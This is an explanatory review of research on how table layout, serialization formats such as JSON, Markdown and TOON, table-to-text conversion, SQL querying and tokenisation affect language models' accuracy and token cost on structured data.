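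Across the 16 table shapes in this experiment, the labelled-column layout scored 36.4% on average and the row layout 34.0%. The difference, 2.3 points before rounding, could be chance. But on tables of 4 rows and 32 columns, the column layout scored 58.0% and the row layout 8.0%. On tables of 32 rows and 4 columns, the row layout scored 52.0% and the column layout 21.3%. These opposite effects nearly cancel in the average, which makes layout appear to matter little.

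The same thing may have happened in *The Mighty ToRR*, which found no consistent effect from its alterations, one of which swapped rows and columns. If swapping helps with some table shapes and hurts with others, its average effect could be small even when its effect on a particular table is large. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues did not break down their main results by shape, so this is only a possibility.

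Ma and colleagues also tested the idea outside tables. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder a list of records such as "Red=apple" and "Blue=apple" and asked which value two groups shared. One version kept each group's records together, and others mixed the groups to increasing degrees. The records were the same in every version, but with 16 values per group, changing their order lowered accuracy from 33% when the groups were kept together to 11% when they were fully mixed.

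The experiments tested only models with about 3 to 4 billion parameters, and the prompt told them to return the value without explanation, so they could not count positions in writing. Real tables also contain clues that the random ones lacked. For example, a model can often recognize that "Brandt AG" is not an amount, which rules out many wrong columns. The researchers did not identify a mechanism, and they departed from their plan by replacing one of the three models and dropping an experiment that turned out to be flawed. The results are strong evidence about how small models look up values in large, uniform tables, but they are only a reason to test larger models on wide tables.

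### What repeated column names cost

JSON records avoid the trade-off between rows and columns by keeping the facts about one order together and putting the column name beside each value. The closest evidence that this helps is that Ma and colleagues' column-by-column layout scored 36.4% over the 16 shapes when each name stood in front of its own column, but 6.0% when all the names were listed at the top. They did not test a row layout with a name beside every value, so the benefit of JSON records on wide tables is a prediction from their results.

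In the order file above, the names in each JSON record take 31 characters with their quotation marks, colons and spaces, while the values take about 22. In a file of 500 orders, the names would take 15,500 characters and the values about 11,000. Compact notations such as TOON save space by stating the names once, but this again puts them far from most of the values. Writing each row as a sentence, the subject of the next section, keeps names and values together, as JSON does.

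JSON used between 14% and 34% more tokens than Markdown for one small model, without clearly improving its accuracy. In *TABQAWORLD*, Kwok, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B three sets of table questions to solve over several steps. It scored 72.2% with JSON and 71.2% with Markdown on the first set, 59.4% and 58.4% on the second, and 30.3% and 36.4% on the third. Each score has a margin of uncertainty of about 3 points, so only the last gap is large enough to suggest a real difference, and it favours Markdown.

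The same model did better when it received a picture of the table, which keeps rows and columns intact. It scored 81.8% on the first set and used fewer tokens than with any of the text formats. On the other two sets, pictures beat the best text format by only 1 to 2 points. These tables were clean digital images, so the result may not hold for scanned documents.

Removing columns that the question cannot need shortens every row of a wide table, which avoids much of the problem in any row-by-row format. Ma and colleagues found that extra columns did far more damage than extra rows in that layout. The removal step must not drop a column the answer depends on, such as the currency beside an amount.

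### When to query the table instead

A pipeline does not have to put the whole table in the prompt. The question about Novak has an exact equivalent in SQL, the standard language for querying databases:

```
SELECT amount FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Novak Tools';
```

In this arrangement, the model receives the question and the schema, a description of the tables and their columns. It writes a query, a database runs it, and the pipeline returns the result. The database finds the right row and column whatever the table's size. For exact lookups in real systems, Ma and colleagues recommend this approach or a program that does the same with a table in memory.

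The case for using a database is even stronger for arithmetic. In tests by Kim and colleagues, models scored 79–84% on looking up a single value but only 51–53% on calculating a summary such as a total, whatever the table's format. Some of the lost marks may come from how the models wrote their numbers rather than from the arithmetic, but a database adds up a column exactly.

Larger models also make mistakes when they have to write out a changed table. Kwok and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to predict how a table of names and counts would look after sorting. It put the names in the right order but gave every person a count of 1, although four of them had counts of 2 or 3. This is a single example, but code would have sorted the rows without changing the values.

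The form of the input still matters when using a schema, because the database description is also part of the prompt. Wu and colleagues cite experiments with GPT-3.5 in which adding three sample rows worked best, and accuracy fell sharply when the description left out the keys, the columns that link one table to another. The sample rows show the model how values are written in the database, for example whether a customer appears as "Novak Tools" or "NOVAK TOOLS LTD".

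SQL suits tables in which each column holds one kind of value and each row describes one thing. A spreadsheet with merged headings, subtotals between the rows and notes in the margin needs restructuring first, which can introduce errors. SQL can count the orders above €1,000, but it cannot judge from a column of comments which customers sound unhappy. Kwok and colleagues consider it less suitable for interpreting meaning in noisy or unstructured data. For questions that depend on meaning, the model has to read the text itself, though a query can first select the relevant rows and columns.

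A query can also return a wrong result without an error message. If the amount column in the order file mixed euros and pounds, the database would add them together and return a meaningless total.

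## Does it help to turn a table into sentences?

A pipeline can rewrite each row of a table as a sentence instead of giving the model a grid or a query tool. Language models learned mostly from ordinary text, so sentences may suit them better than cells separated by bars or commas. Sentences can also go in the same search index as a company's other documents.

Researchers call turning a table into sentences "table-to-text", a term that also covers describing a table for human readers. *Toward Real-World Table Agents* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists both uses. *T2R-bench* (2025) is an example of the second, testing how well models write whole reports from industrial tables. A good report leaves out most of the table, but sentences that replace a table in a pipeline have to keep all of it, because nobody knows in advance which value a later question will need.

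### Four ways to write one row

Min, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Table-to-Text Methods on Augmenting LLM-based Question Answering*, compared four methods. Applied to the Harlow order, with all five of its fields, they would work roughly like this:

1. Keep the table in Markdown. A script adds the bars, and the row becomes `| 10482 | Harlow Ltd | EUR | 1250.00 | 2026-03-14 |` under a line of column names.
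2. Fill a fixed template. Someone writes a sentence with gaps, and a script copies the cells into them: "The customer of the order named 10482 is Harlow Ltd. Its currency is EUR. Its amount is 1250.00. Its date is 2026-03-14."
3. Use a fine-tuned table-to-text model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, in this case on tables paired with descriptions. Such a model might write: "Harlow Ltd placed order 10482 for 1250.00 EUR."
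4. Ask a general language model. Min and colleagues gave ChatGPT one worked example and told it to describe the table using only the table's content. It might write: "The table shows an order from Harlow Ltd for €1,250, placed on 14 March 2026."

The last two sentences are invented, but they show the main risk. Both read well, yet the first omits the date and the second omits the order number. A script that copies every cell cannot leave out a value this way.

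### Templates in an early test

*TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2022) used sentences to classify table rows, for example to predict from a person's age, education and other details whether they earn more than $50,000. It compared nine ways of writing a row, mostly with T0, an 11-billion-parameter model. A template such as "The age is 42. The education is Master." worked best when the model had few or no training examples.

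Its advantage over a plain list of names and values disappeared by eight training examples. By 256 examples, even lists without column names, or with the wrong names, came close to the best method. The model could learn from the examples what each position meant, but a model that sees a table for the first time in a prompt has no such examples.

Three of the nine methods had a language model write the sentences, and none of the three performed as well as the templates, even with many training examples. The models left out some values and invented others. GPT-3 added "this car is a good choice" to one row, which effectively answered the task of rating the car. Fixed templates are still used for this kind of task. *VRLLM* (2026) writes each row in a fixed order, with or without field names, which takes 600 to 1,300 tokens.

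### Fine-tuning and search

Min and colleagues tested their four methods on 170 technical documents about communications products, in which tables held about 18% of the words. They converted the tables with each method and merged the results with the remaining text to make four versions of the collection. They then asked 500 questions from a product support platform. Experts wrote the reference answers, which drew on both tables and text.

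They used each version in two ways. In the first, they trained six models on the collection and on sample questions, and the models answered from what they had learned. In the second, a RAG system searched the collection for the three most relevant chunks and gave them to one of four models. Three people and GPT-4 scored every answer from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the expert's. The table shows the average score over the models in each group.

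| Method | Fine-tuning, people's score | Fine-tuning, GPT-4's score | RAG, people's score | RAG, GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown | 2.54 | 2.36 | 3.73 | 3.59 |
| Template | 2.51 | 2.45 | 3.63 | 3.27 |
| Fine-tuned table-to-text model | 2.65 | 2.69 | 3.52 | 3.22 |
| ChatGPT description | 2.67 | 2.87 | 3.92 | 3.62 |

ChatGPT's descriptions have the highest average score in every column, but in the RAG system GPT-4 scored them only 0.03 points higher than Markdown on average. For the largest RAG model, Llama-2-70B, people gave higher scores to the answers from the descriptions (4.09 against 3.94), while GPT-4 gave higher scores to those from Markdown (3.74 against 3.54). The fine-tuned table-to-text model came second in fine-tuning and last in RAG.

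The three human raters were co-authors of the paper, although they did not know which method produced each answer. All the models that answered the questions date from 2023 or earlier.

Comparing the template with Markdown is the fairest test of whether sentences help, because scripts produced both from the same cells. The two scored nearly the same in fine-tuning. In RAG, the template scored 0.10 points lower than Markdown with human raters and 0.32 points lower with GPT-4 as the rater. Rewriting the rows as sentences therefore did not help the RAG system by itself, and the advantage of ChatGPT's descriptions must come from something else about them.

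Min and colleagues suggest that vocabulary explains the fine-tuning results. ChatGPT's version of the collection contained 2.25 million uses of technical terms from the test questions, compared with 0.82 million in the Markdown version, because ChatGPT tended to repeat the product's name where the template wrote "its". A model may learn more about a product if its name appears more often in the training data. This explanation is plausible, but a comparison of only four methods can't confirm it.

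For RAG, they point to the search, which can return different passages depending on how the table is written. One question was how to change the entries in a certain network table, and the correct answer was that nobody can. With the Markdown version and ChatGPT's version, the search found the passage that said so. With the other two versions, it returned passages about a different protocol, and Llama-2-70B replied that it did not know.

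### What a generated description can lose

A description is faithful if the table directly supports everything in it. The instructions to human raters in *SCOPE* (2025) also require that it not distort, omit or add information. A few descriptions of the Harlow order show how a fluent sentence can be unfaithful.

| Description | What went wrong | Question it spoils |
|---|---|---|
| "Harlow Ltd ordered goods for €1,250 on 14 March 2026." | Dropped the order number | What is the amount of order 10482? |
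| "Harlow Ltd and Novak Tools placed orders worth €1,630.50." | Merged two rows into one total | How much did Harlow Ltd order? |
| "Harlow Ltd paid €1,250 on 14 March 2026." | Turned an order into a payment | Has Harlow Ltd paid? |

If a model gives a wrong answer because the sentences omit or misstate what was in the table, the error is little evidence of whether sentences are a good format. A gain can also mislead, because the model that writes the sentences may add true and useful information that the table lacked. A comparison of formats therefore needs a separate check that the sentences and the table contain the same information.

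The examples Min and colleagues print contain several such faults. A product listed as "No structural, built-in" became one with "no structural built-in", which lost the fact that it was built in. For a table of indicator lights whose first column held only dashes, the fine-tuned model treated the dash as the name of every light and described several of them as "a function that can be expressed as a function".

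In a third example, the original table allows two devices of a certain type in a group and requires them to have different IP addresses. All four versions, including the Markdown one, allow two to eight devices and require the same address. Before applying any method, the researchers copied the contents of each merged cell into every cell it covered. This step probably caused the error, which even a script that copies cells perfectly would reproduce.

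Prompts also differ in which errors they are meant to prevent. Min and colleagues told ChatGPT not to add anything from outside the table, but did not tell it to include every value. The prompt in *TableMaster* (2025) requires every detail and number, but allows outside knowledge "to enhance clarity". A pipeline that replaces the table with a description needs a prompt that both forbids additions and requires completeness, and should still check the output.

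It is harder to say how often generated descriptions are unfaithful. In *T2R-bench*, 22% of the errors found in model-written reports were wrong numbers and 17% were missing key points, but these percentages do not show how often a report contained an error.

A program can check a description against its table. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026) turns each generated statement into a small Python program that tests whether the table supports it. This would catch the wrong total for Harlow but not a missing order number, because there is no statement about it to test. To find omissions, a program has to check that the text contains every cell of the table.

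### Tests with the same facts in both forms

*Better Think with Tables* (2024) compares tables with prose, using lists of 100 footballers, films or people. To try to keep the facts identical, the researchers cut anything from the prose that was not in the table. They gave eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, requests such as "Give me the soccer players with nationality Argentina and preferred foot is left foot".

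Tables did better on average for all six kinds of request. The 40.29% gain reported in the abstract is an average of relative gains. In percentage points, the average gain was 5.34 across the five kinds of request scored in percent. Nearly half of that came from requests to update entries, where the average score rose from 8.5% to 20.5%.

For the footballers, they also tested sentences with a fixed template. The table below gives the averages over the eight models.

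| Request | Free prose | Template sentences | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find matching players (F1) | 68.3 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Delete matching players (F1) | 43.2 | 45.8 | 50.4 |
| Update matching players (F1) | 12.7 | 14.3 | 29.8 |
| Find the highest or lowest (accuracy) | 30.9 | 32.0 | 31.3 |
| Add up numbers (accuracy) | 13.9 | 16.5 | 15.6 |
| Count players (average error, lower is better) | 8.05 | 6.92 | 6.28 |

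Template sentences beat free prose on every request, so regular wording helps even without a table. The table's advantage over template sentences was clearest when the model had to pick out rows meeting two conditions. The template was about a point better than the table for finding an extreme value or adding up numbers, a difference too small to mean much.

Two reasoning models, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, found the matching players in free-form prose with F1 scores of 97.4 and 99.3. Telling them to convert the prose into a table before answering added at most 0.3 points. Newer models may therefore gain little from a table on simple lookups of this size.

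Sentences also did slightly worse in a larger test on real tables. Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025), in *Same Content, Different Representations*, took some columns out of each table and rewrote them as sentences in a single text column. GPT-4o drafted the sentence templates, the researchers corrected them, and a program filled in the values. On 1,628 questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 45.4% to 41.9%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 52.1% to 50.8%, and Qwen3-235B's from 38.2% to 36.7%.

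GPT-4o scored 46.5% when only the columns the question was about were rewritten as sentences, its best result among the versions with sentences. It scored 43.3% when the sentences held only the other columns. A pipeline can choose the relevant columns only if it has the question before it prepares the table.

The results do not show that sentences help most with wide tables, although this might be expected because sentences keep each value close to its column name. On tables with more than 20 columns, GPT-4o lost 2.3 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed the same and Qwen3 gained 2.2. This is a weak test because it had only 89 questions and most columns may have stayed in the grid.

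The loss was far greater for systems that write SQL queries. One fell from 69.1% to 38.7% and another from 69.6% to 24.1%. To rank suppliers by account balance, for example, a query needs a balance column, but the rewriting had moved the balances into sentences. A company that keeps only the sentences gives up the most reliable way to answer such questions.

Sentences do not clearly improve the search, even when every fact is present. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable*, wrote tables in six formats, including CSV, HTML, Markdown and two ways of turning rows into sentences. For each question, they searched near-identical tables for the one that could answer it. One search model ranked the right table first for 18.6% to 25.7% of the questions, depending on the format. The low scores in every format suggest that the main difficulty was telling similar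 tables apart.

Shortening the sentences did more harm. When the researchers kept only the values needed to identify the relevant row, the right table appeared among the first five results for 70.3% of questions, down from 80.0%, with one search model and for 62.6%, down from 76.8%, with another. Dropping a column from a table's description can therefore make the table harder to find, even if the description still contains the answer.

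In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) wrote the same invented facts as prose, tables and other formats, and found that no ranking of the formats held for all models. A team that wants sentences for its search index can generate them with a template that includes every column, and link each sentence to its original row. Once the search finds a row, the pipeline can give the model the original table or query the database.

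## Why can form matter when the content is the same?

A person can see that an order written in Markdown and the same order written in CSV are the same, but a language model receives two different sequences of tokens and can learn only through training that they mean the same thing. Researchers have proposed several reasons why models learn this imperfectly, some concerning the text that reaches the model and others concerning what the model does with it.

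### Where the text is cut

A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, splits it in different places depending on the surrounding characters. *TokSuite* (2025) describes some tokenisers that keep every character and others that turn any run of spaces, tabs and line breaks into a single space, which removes the indentation that Python code relies on. *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* (2026) describes another common effect, in which the same word can become a different token depending on whether a space comes before it.

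Tokenisation varies more for numbers. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models give each digit its own token, while newer Llama models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. Grouping digits can cut a date in the wrong places. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of 20250312 (12 March 2025), which a tokeniser may cut into "202", "503" and "12", so that neither the year nor the month has its own token.

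Researchers tested several models on questions involving dates in six formats. GPT-4o-mini answered 71.2% correctly when the dates had slashes, as in 14/03/2025, and 61.2% when the same dates had none. Tokenization doesn't explain the whole drop, because slashes also show any reader where the day ends and the month begins. Across six models and six formats, accuracy tended to fall as the token boundaries matched the parts of the date less well, but the correlation was only moderate (−0.42, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation).

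The link between dates that a tokeniser splits badly and wrong answers almost disappears in languages with plenty of training text. For *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) wrote 15,000 date and time questions in five languages. The correlation between badly split dates and accuracy in date arithmetic was −0.97 in Hausa, −0.89 in Arabic and −0.17 in English. The researchers suggest that models have seen so many split English dates that they have learned to put the pieces back together. Another possible explanation for the Hausa result is that a developer who used little Hausa text is likely to end up with both a tokeniser that breaks up Hausa month names and a model that is poor at Hausa.

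In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) ran a cleaner test by changing how text was split into tokens without changing any characters. For example, a model that normally receives "probable" as one token may also have the tokens "prob" and "able", which spell the same word. They re-split whole programming and maths problems this way and gave them to OLMo-2-7B, a small open model. If the model had learned only the usual splits, the new prompts would have been gibberish to it, and if the splits made no difference, its answers would never have changed.

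The result was between these extremes. The model usually still understood the task, but its answers varied. Some unusual cuts led it to solve problems it had failed with the usual ones, while others made it fail problems it normally found easy. It handled unusual cuts better as training went on, and much better once its developers trained it on example answers to instructions. The experiment shows that token boundaries alone can change an answer, though recutting a whole prompt is a much bigger change than adding a stray space. Developers can also train for this tolerance directly. *StochasTok* (2025) found that a model gave more consistent answers if its training text had been cut in varied ways.

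### What the model has seen before

A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training text, so it gets the most practice with the formats most common in that text. The familiarity hypothesis is that models make more mistakes with rarer formats, even when the content is the same.

In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of form using 336 sums written in six number notations. They counted how often each notation appeared in samples from four public collections of training text. They then estimated how much each notation changed the odds of a right answer, separately from the effect of the number of tokens per digit.

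| Notation | Share of the six in training text | Odds of a right answer, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 922,436.38 | 63.3% | 1 |
| 922 436,38 | 10.2% | 0.23 |
| 9,22,436.38 | 9.5% | 0.26 |
| 922 436.38 | 8.3% | 0.37 |
| 922.436,38 | 6.6% | 0.10 |
| 922'436,38 | 2.1% | 0.28 |

A model that got 90% of the sums right with numbers written like 922,436.38 would get about 48% right with numbers written like 922.436,38, if nothing else changed. Tokenisation cannot explain this gap for GPT-4o, because its tokeniser splits both numbers in the same places. Tokenisation does have a separate effect, as each additional token per digit multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 0.6.

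The most common notation did best, as the hypothesis predicts, but the rarest did better than three more common ones. Reddy and colleagues point out that groups of digits separated by full stops often appear in training text as IP addresses, which identify computers on a network and are not added together. Ambiguity may also play a part. In "922.436,38 + 4.359", only the comma in the first number shows that 4.359 is over four thousand.

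Adding two worked examples to the prompt multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 5.4, which means that much of the loss came from ambiguity about which convention applied. In most test conditions, the models also had to answer in the same notation, so some errors may have come from writing the number rather than reading it.

Precise estimates of Markdown's share of training data are not public, according to *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026), and the evidence that the share is large is mostly indirect. Widely used collections draw on GitHub and Stack Exchange, where people write in Markdown. Models also produce headings and bullet points that nobody asked for. Llama 3.1 8B did this even before it was trained to follow instructions, producing 28 Markdown features in ten samples.

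*MDEval* (2025) offers contrary evidence. It describes removing Markdown from training text as a common practice, cites Llama 3 as an example, and concludes that models learn Markdown mainly in the later stage of fine-tuning. In any case, a model that tends to write Markdown will not necessarily read it more accurately than HTML.

### A grid in a single line

Some formats make models less accurate because they hide relations that a page shows by position. Lo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When 2D Tasks Meet 1D Serialization*, call this "serialization friction". When an 8-by-8 grid is written out row by row, the cell to the right of any cell comes next in the text, but the cell below it comes eight places later. On a 20-column grid, it comes twenty places later. Every value is still there, but the model has to work out from their order which ones are neighbours.

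They chose three tasks that depend on such relations. The first was transposing a matrix, or turning its rows into columns. The second was Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to its eight neighbours. The third was LU decomposition, which splits a matrix into two triangular ones whose product is the original. They trained GLM-4-9B, a text model, on the written-out grids, and Glyph, a version of GLM that also accepts images, on pictures of the same grids.

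| Task | Grid size | Text | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transpose | 12 × 12 | 92.7% | over 90% |
| Transpose | 20 × 20 | 0.8% | 90.8% |
| Game of Life | 4 × 4 | 86.5% | over 99.7% |
| Game of Life | 8 × 8 | 46.6% | over 99.7% |
| LU decomposition, trained on 3 × 3 | 3 × 3 | 99.8% | 98.3% |
| LU decomposition, trained on 3 × 3 | 4 × 4 | 15.3% | 88.4% |

The errors with text also formed patterns. In the transpose task, they clustered in the lower right of the matrix, especially in larger matrices. In the Game of Life, where every cell depends on its neighbours, they were spread over the whole grid. In LU decomposition, they were concentrated in the later rows and columns. The LU pattern is weaker evidence for friction because each step uses earlier results, so mistakes would accumulate towards the end in any format.

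Lo and colleagues tested whether pictures help because of their layout or simply because the model has an image reader. They made pictures of the written-out text, with the numbers running on from line to line and the columns no longer aligned. On the transpose task, these pictures gave worse results than plain text, and pictures of the proper grid gave the best, so layout mattered even within the same image model.

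The size of the gap between text and pictures is harder to interpret, because the two models differ in more than layout. When the researchers trained the text model to do LU decomposition on matrices of mixed sizes, it scored 0.6% or less on every size, including the 3 × 3 matrices it had almost mastered when trained on them alone. That looks more like a failed training run than a limit of text. The tasks are also synthetic, and office workers rarely need to transpose a table. But looking up a value under a distant column name depends on the same kind of alignment, and the results fit what Ma and colleagues found about relational locality in tables.

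### Inside the network

A model processes text in a stack of layers. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* measured how each layer distributes its attention in 16 models and found three phases. Early layers spread attention over the whole table, middle layers concentrate it on the cells relevant to the question, and late layers strengthen the influence of those cells on the answer. Blocking attention to the table in a quarter of the layers lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 points when those layers were in the first half of the stack. Blocking the last quarter did little harm to Llama models but a lot to Qwen models.

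HTML tables spread attention more widely than Markdown tables did in the early layers, perhaps because HTML uses more tokens. In deeper layers, the internal representations of the two formats became more alike. Accuracy usually differed by only one or two points, and most of these differences were within the margin of uncertainty. The largest was 4 points in favour of Markdown, when Llama-3.1-8B reasoned step by step. A separate comparison in *TABQAWORLD* linked JSON's repeated column names to more attention on the table, better lookups and worse calculations across several rows.

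Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, reached a less reassuring result with small, mostly older models. In Llama-3.2-3B, the internal representations of prompts with the same meaning moved further apart as the prompts passed through the model's layers. The table study judged similarity from a two-dimensional map, which does not preserve distances, while Liu and Chu measured raw distance, which can grow simply because the representations get larger.

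One study combined 12 prompt templates with 500 questions from each of several tests and recorded the raw scores that models gave to possible next tokens. In all but the two smallest GPT-2 models, the template explained more of the variation in the scores than the question did.

A template can explain most of the variation in a model's scores without changing a single answer, because it can shift the scores of all the options together. Suppose a model gives option A a score of 5 and option B a score of 3 with one template, and 9 and 7 with another. Both scores rise by 4 points, but the gap between them is still 2, so the options' relative probabilities are the same. Even if the template explains most of the variation in scores, it doesn't necessarily matter more than the question for the answer.

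Liu and Chu also compared kinds of prompt change in one model, Qwen1.5-4B. Typos shifted its internal representations most, then errors in spacing, capitals and punctuation, then paraphrases. They attribute this to tokenisation, since a typo breaks up a word's usual tokens while a paraphrase leaves most of the prompt's tokens intact. This fits the results of Romanou and colleagues, whose models lost much more accuracy from damaged words than from paraphrases.

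A change in form can alter how a model reaches an answer even when the answer stays the same. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, hid words from the input and used the changes in score to measure how combinations of words jointly push a model towards an answer. In a question about which of four animals does not lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template turned the combined effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" from clearly positive (0.52) to slightly negative (−0.06), and the model switched from the right answer to a wrong one.

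Even when the answer did not change, most of the important combinations reversed direction, more than doubled or fell by more than half. A team that checks only whether a new template gives the same answers may therefore miss that some of those answers have become fragile.

### Why models disagree about the best format

The hardest result to explain is that the best format differs between models. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) compared HTML tables with a form of Markdown in 11 systems that searched a collection of documents, and HTML gave better results in seven. All the GPT models did at least as well with HTML, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did substantially better with Markdown. In *TeleTables* (2026), a test on telecommunications tables, Qwen2.5-32B scored 85.6% with HTML and 83.6% with Markdown, while the Llama models did best with Markdown. Some gaps are tiny, such as the 0.2 points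 between Markdown and JSON for Llama-3.3-70B.

Serialization friction can predict which tables will cause trouble, but not these reversals between models, because every model receives the same flattened table. The attention and score analyses describe what happens in a particular model after it receives a format, but they do not yet predict which format will score higher. For instance, HTML spread attention more widely than Markdown, but Qwen3-30B-A3B still scored 2 points higher with HTML.

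Differences in tokenisation can predict some reversals between models, but not all of them. He and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's best format on MMLU was GPT-4-turbo's worst, although both models use the same tokeniser. Models with different tokenisers can also behave similarly. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found the same general pattern in how Qwen3 and Olmo3 compare quantities, although Qwen3 mostly splits numbers into single digits and Olmo3 into groups of three.

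Familiarity most naturally predicts reversals between models, since developers train their models on different mixtures of text. Both *OfficeQA Pro* and *TeleTables* offer it as the likely cause, but neither tested it. Without counts of the formats in each model's training data, the explanation fits any result, because whichever format works best can be called the familiar one. For example, *TeleTables* attributes the Llama models' preference for Markdown to their pretraining, but according to *MDEval*, Meta removed Markdown from the pretraining data.

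Some differences in which format works best may come from neither the tokeniser nor the training text. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B share a tokeniser and learned from largely the same text, but in tests by Su and colleagues they had different best and worst delimiters on MMLU. Chance may explain part of this, since the best few delimiters may have had similar scores. A fair test of whether familiar formats work better would use a model such as OLMo, whose developers publish its training data. Researchers could count how often each format appears in that data and predict which ones the model will handle best before measuring its accuracy.

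## Do stronger models and longer inputs change how much format matters?

Many of the largest measured format effects came from small or old models working on short inputs. A pipeline built today may use a much stronger model and give it far more text. A stronger model might cope better with an awkward format, but more text or more instructions at once might make the format matter more.

In older models, size alone did not make scores more consistent across prompts. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites tests of the Llama-2 chat models, released in 2023. The 70-billion-parameter version scored higher on average than the 7-billion version, but its scores varied slightly more from prompt to prompt, with a 45-point gap between its best and worst.

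### Eleven models and one database

*Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026) tested 11 models in 9,649 runs. In the main experiment, models wrote an SQL query to answer each question about a retail company's database. They needed the schema of its 24 tables, which McMillan wrote in YAML, Markdown, JSON and TOON, a compact notation that aims to use fewer tokens than JSON.

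The models worked as agents that could call tools over several steps. One tool, grep, searched the schema files for lines containing a given text, and another read parts of a file. A query counted as correct if its result overlapped with the reference result by at least 90%.

Average accuracy was 75.4% with YAML, 74.9% with Markdown, and 72.3% with both JSON and TOON. These differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.484), so gaps at least this large would appear nearly half the time even if format had no effect. Individual models' accuracy varied more across formats.

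| Model | YAML | Markdown | JSON | TOON | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 86% | 88% | 90% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 84% | 88% | 83% | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 83% | 85% | 83% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78% | 78% | 76% | 76% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 79% | 75% | 74% | 5.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 72% | 73% | 75% | 12.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | 73% | 80% | 79% | 70% | 10.2 |
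| Kimi K2 (open) | 82% | 71% | 77% | 71% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout (open) | 60% | 72% | 59% | 61% | 13.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 58% | 71% | 51% | 63% | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-32B (open) | 54% | 49% | 45% | 48% | 9.8 |

McMillan summarises the spreads as 1.6 to 5.4 points for frontier models and 9.8 to 20.1 for open ones, but the first range leaves out Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper commercial model with a spread of 12.2. The average spread still shrinks as models get stronger, from 12.9 points for the open models to 6.3 for the three cheaper commercial models and 4.1 for the three strongest.

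Chance could explain much of this. McMillan used 100 questions and ran each combination of question, model and format once. If a model scored about 80% with each of four equally good formats, the best and worst of four independent scores would differ by about 8 points on average, or about 10 if it scored 65%. The expected gap is smaller here because every format had the same questions, but the strongest models' gaps are still consistent with format having no effect. Among the open models, only Llama 4 Maverick's gap is far larger than chance could produce.

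The model mattered more than the format. The three strongest models averaged 86.0% and the open models 64.6%. On the easiest questions, all groups scored 94–96%. On the hardest, which needed five or more tables, the strongest models scored 64% and the open models 27%.

Some of the open models' trouble may have come from searching the files rather than reading the format. When McMillan put the whole schema (about 6,000 tokens) in the prompt instead, the open models scored 7.7 points higher, mostly because of gains by Qwen3-32B and Llama 4 Maverick. The commercial models scored 2.7 points lower.

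*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, found a similar split between stronger and mid-tier models when agents had to open a simulator's long reports through a table of contents. Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.4 did at least as well as with the full text and used 11–57% fewer input tokens, while the mid-tier models lost 7.5 to 9.5 points. With the same simulator, *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) found that agents using the table of contents computed the correct value about as often as agents given the full text, but gave it as their answer less often.

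Format also affected how models interpreted ambiguous questions. "Customer state" could mean the customer's home address or the address on the transaction. 72% of the models chose one of these readings with Markdown, compared with 33% with YAML. Claude Opus 4.5 handled such questions correctly in every format.

### Why a smaller file used more tokens

Providers usually charge by the token, so two formats with equal accuracy can differ in cost. TOON stands for Token-Oriented Object Notation. As Kutschka and Geiger (2026) explain in *Notation Matters*, it replaces JSON's braces and quotation marks with indentation, and it writes lists of similar records as a table with the field names stated once. The three orders from the wholesaler's file would look like this:

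```
orders[3]{order,customer,amount}:
  10482,Harlow Ltd,1250.00
  10483,Novak Tools,380.50
  10484,Brandt AG,2115.00
```

This takes 113 characters, compared with 190 for the JSON records and 95 for CSV. TOON's documentation reports a test with 209 questions and four inexpensive commercial models. Accuracy was 76.4% with TOON and 75.0% with JSON, and TOON used 39.9% fewer tokens. Removing the optional spaces and line breaks from JSON achieved most of that saving. This compact JSON used 3,104 tokens, 345 more than TOON, though its accuracy was slightly lower (73.7%).

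In McMillan's experiment, the TOON files were about 25% smaller than the YAML files, but the agents used 38% more tokens with them. They used 12,729 tokens on average with YAML, 16,320 with JSON, 17,625 with TOON and 20,382 with Markdown. (McMillan also gives an average TOON-to-YAML ratio of 1.18, perhaps because the 38% figure gives more weight to the models that used the most tokens.)

TOON used more tokens partly because each line of a TOON file holds more of the schema, so each grep match returned more text. Some models also needed more searches. McMillan's version marked tables and columns with the keywords TABLE and COL, and these models tried search patterns from SQL, JSON and YAML before they found the right one. In the worst case, Claude Haiku 4.5 searched 16 times for something it had found in three searches with YAML.

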